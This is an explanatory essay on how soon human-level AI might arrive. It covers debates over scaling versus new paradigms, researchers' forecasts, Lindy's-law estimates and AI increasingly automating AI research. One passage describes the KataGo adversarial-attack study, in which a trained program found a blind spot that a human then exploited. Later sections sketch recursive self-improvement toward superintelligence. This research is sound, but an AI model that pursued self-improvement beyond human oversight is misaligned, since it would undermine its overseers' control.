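Ilya Sutskever helped start the race to build larger models and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025, according to The Decoder, he called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said an age of research was beginning. Scaling had worked so reliably that every company did it, but the supply of text is limited, and more resources no longer guarantee a big improvement. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his prediction that making models another hundred times larger would help but wouldn't transform what they can do.

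We can't tell from the loss formulas whether he is right, because they don't show what a model would be able to do. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a hundred times as much computing power would remove a little more than half of the loss that better training can still remove. In the same interview Sutskever guessed that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, and he expected developers to release it gradually. Somewhat like a bright teenager, the system he had in mind would be a very capable learner but would still have to learn each job.

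Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives a smaller number. In January 2026 he said human-level AI needs one or two more real breakthroughs, according to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of a podcast he recorded at Davos. The gaps he usually mentions are that models stop learning after training, plan poorly over long periods, and are very good at some things but weak at others that seem no harder. He has also acknowledged that scaling up existing methods might be enough. His estimate of the number of missing ideas is about as low as any, but he doesn't conclude that the last one will cause a leap.

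Yann LeCun is more certain that language models are the wrong approach. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants to build systems that learn how the world works, largely from video, by predicting in general terms what will happen. Such a system might predict that a glass will break when it falls off a table, without predicting where each piece will land. But LeCun doesn't expect a leap either. In a 2024 interview with the podcast host Lex Fridman, he said human-level AI would not arrive in a single event, and rejected the idea that someone will discover its secret and switch on a machine that has it.

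Sutskever and LeCun have a financial interest in this question, because both run companies whose appeal to investors depends on the claim that the large laboratories are missing something. The large laboratories do too, having raised far more money on the claim that their methods will keep working.

### Russell's later view

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, said AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs in several areas besides language, including making decisions over long periods and using existing knowledge to learn more. He called these breakthroughs "inherently unpredictable". But he also wrote that there would be no single moment when AI exceeds human intelligence, because its abilities are too uneven. Search engines, for example, have excellent memory but can't plan, and chess programs are the reverse. By the time one system is good at everything, it will already be far better than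 people at many things.

Before an AI summit in India in early 2026, he repeated that AI was "still several major breakthroughs away" from human level (Hindustan Times, *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*). He said he had never believed that larger language models and more computing power would produce real intelligence. He told Sinha in *75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed* that there was about a 75% chance the current effort would fail because of technical limits. The remaining chance of about 25% is high, given that he thinks success could lead to a conflict that people would lose.

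Stuart Russell's technical objection is that the field is "stuck in a paradigm" of training circuits, according to Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*. A circuit here is a fixed network that numbers pass through once, layer by layer. He would prefer systems that learn something more like computer programs, which he thinks would need far less data and energy.

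Go is an example of what he means. Two stones of the same colour belong to the same group if a chain of neighbouring stones of that colour connects them. A short program can check this on a board of any size by starting with one stone and repeatedly adding neighbours of the same colour. A fixed network has no such loop, so it has to learn approximations for groups of different shapes and sizes. In 2022 and 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player. It learned to win by letting KataGo surround one of its groups and then surrounding KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. One of the researchers, a good amateur, learned the method and used it to beat strong Go programs without a computer's help.

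This is good evidence that a network can play brilliantly without having learned a basic concept correctly, but weaker evidence that language models need replacing. A reasoning model can repeat a step as often as necessary by writing it out, and an agent can write an ordinary program and run it. So developers have added some of what Russell wants to the systems he criticises, while still training large networks.

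His forecasts since the book have a mixed record. In 2022 he thought AI would probably move away from training one big network over the coming decade and back towards systems with separate, well-defined parts based on logic and probability. Four years later the leading systems still have a huge trained network at their centre, though they use more conventional software around it than before. He told Sinha that AI had taken "one major step—maybe one and a half" since ChatGPT's release, counting GPT-4 as the full step and agents as the half.

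Russell said in 2019 that "several" breakthroughs were missing, and he still says so, although machines have since acquired most of the language ability on his list and large parts of two other items. He could reply that these systems only imitate the abilities he meant. But if the number of missing breakthroughs doesn't fall when machines pass tests that once seemed to require them, it isn't much use for judging how close human-level AI is.

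### Surveys, and the case for present methods

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Among the respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The survey shows that most academic researchers thought new ideas were needed, but it had no question about whether they expected a leap. "Current approaches" is also vague. Before o1-preview came out in September 2024, a researcher might have counted training models to reason as a new idea, though most would probably call it a current approach today. Most of the progress with agents also came after the survey. Experts have tended to be too cautious about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts regularly,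 said in 2026 that recent test results suggested its typical expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Doubts about scaling are still common. Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford AI100 report* that the latest report from Stanford's hundred-year study of AI finds scaling is hitting limits. But the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no slowdown up to June 2026. Both could be true for a while if laboratories keep up the pace by spending more for each improvement.

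People who think present methods will suffice argue mostly from past predictions that failed. Experts have repeatedly named something that language models could never do without a new approach, and within a year or two models were doing it. Examples include tests of common sense and the ARC-AGI puzzles. They think anyone who names a new barrier should explain how to measure it and why progress on it hasn't already begun. Greenblatt held a moderate version of their view in 2025. He thought that if human-level AI, or at least full automation of AI research, arrived before 2035, there was about a 65% chance that it would come mainly from scaling up language models and training them with reinforcement learning.

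This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what language models can't do. It is less convincing as proof that no barrier exists, because models most quickly acquired the abilities that people could test easily and train for. The ability to learn a job over six months is much harder to test.

### If a new idea is necessary, is it far off?

Scott Alexander, who reviewed Russell's book in 2020, thinks the argument over whether language models can reach human level matters less than both sides suppose. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026), he grants for the sake of argument that they never can, but denies that human-level AI must therefore be far away.

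He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, by which something that has lasted for some time will typically last about as long again. If the last advance of a certain size came $T$ years ago, the chance that the next one takes more than another $t$ years is

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old, so $T = 9$, which gives an even chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so $T = 16$ for an advance as big as that, and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. These dates are about as early as those given by many people who expect language models to be enough. Alexander thinks the true dates may be earlier, because the number of researchers has grown very fast and AI is starting to help them.

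The result depends heavily on which earlier advance the missing one resembles. Reasoning models are only two years old, so the same rule gives a 25% chance of another idea that big within eight months. Neural networks go back about 70 years, so an idea of that size has a 25% chance of arriving within 23 years. The rule also estimates only when the next big idea will arrive, and that idea may not be the missing one. If human-level AI requires two ideas as important as the transformer, and researchers look for both at the same time, the chance of finding both within three years is only about 6%.

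Even so, Alexander is right that "needs a new paradigm" doesn't mean "decades away". Sutskever and Byrnes both think language models aren't enough, yet Sutskever guesses 5 to 20 years and Byrnes 5 to 25. Both think people shouldn't wait to prepare.

Alexander doesn't expect a jump. In his account, laboratories take up new ideas when the old ones stop turning computing power into better results. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the many proposals they already have. He thinks one of these will work and progress will resume where it stopped, at about the same rate.

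But he also gives a reason to expect something faster. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, and he says most of that time went into scaling up. A company that finds a new method in 2030 will already have the data centres to train a very large model with it almost at once, which is what Bostrom calls a hardware overhang. If the new method is only slightly better at that size, progress will continue smoothly, as Alexander expects. If its advantage is as large as the transformer's over the LSTM was in 2023, the first large model could be years ahead of the trend. A few months may also be too short for the search, since a method that only helps at large scale can look useless in a small experiment.

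### When AI looks for the ideas

AI might find the missing ideas instead of people. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger models with more data, new paradigms, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself. Self-improvement could also produce new paradigms, and it may begin before AI reaches human level at everything.

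This would matter most if several ideas are missing. With four missing breakthroughs that each take ten years on average to find, the chance of finding them all within two years was about one in a thousand. If AI made the search three times as fast, the chance would be almost 40 times higher:

$$\left(1 - e^{-6/10}\right)^4 \approx 0.04$$

Russell took some comfort from the number of breakthroughs still missing, and AI researchers would reduce that comfort more than any single discovery.

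The laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much research AI already does. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervise the work. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still decide what to research. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the intern's successes on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

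These shares sound larger than their likely effect on the speed of research. Suppose that Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, and that people did the rest no faster than before. Research would speed up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

At 80% the factor would be five, at 95% it would be 20, and at 99%, 100. So a steady rise in the share of work that AI can do might have modest effects for a long time and then very large ones near the end. In practice, the last few percent may include the hardest decisions, and experiments would still have to wait for computing power.

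Finding a new idea also takes more than doing assigned tasks well. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. METR's staff also asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the evaluations useful. Mathematics looks more promising, if the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis is sound, but VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. A mathematician can also check a proof for very little money, whereas a laboratory may have to train a large model to test an idea about AI.

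Some researchers expect these limits to disappear fairly soon. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported in September 2026 on a paper by more than 20 researchers, who say that some tentative extrapolations point to AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) doubts, as Hanson did in 2008, that AI's help with AI research will lead to a runaway increase.

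AI can speed up research without causing an explosion. Suppose better AI makes research 10% faster, which leads to a further gain of 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, each gain 0.6 times the one before. The total gain would level off at 25%. If each gain were instead 1.1 times the one before, the gains would keep growing, as in Yudkowsky's example of the reactor. Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If they are right, AI adds to progress, but people and money still have to supply most of it.

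The loops could become strong enough without a new paradigm, or a new paradigm could appear first, but the most abrupt outcome would combine the two. Byrnes thinks that 30 person-years of work might be enough to turn the first brain-like AI into a superintelligence. If he is right about that but wrong that language models will never be real researchers, a thousand agents, each as capable and fast as a person, could do this work in 11 days. Most of the delay would then come from waiting for experiments, since by Byrnes's figures a single training run on ten chips would take about three weeks.
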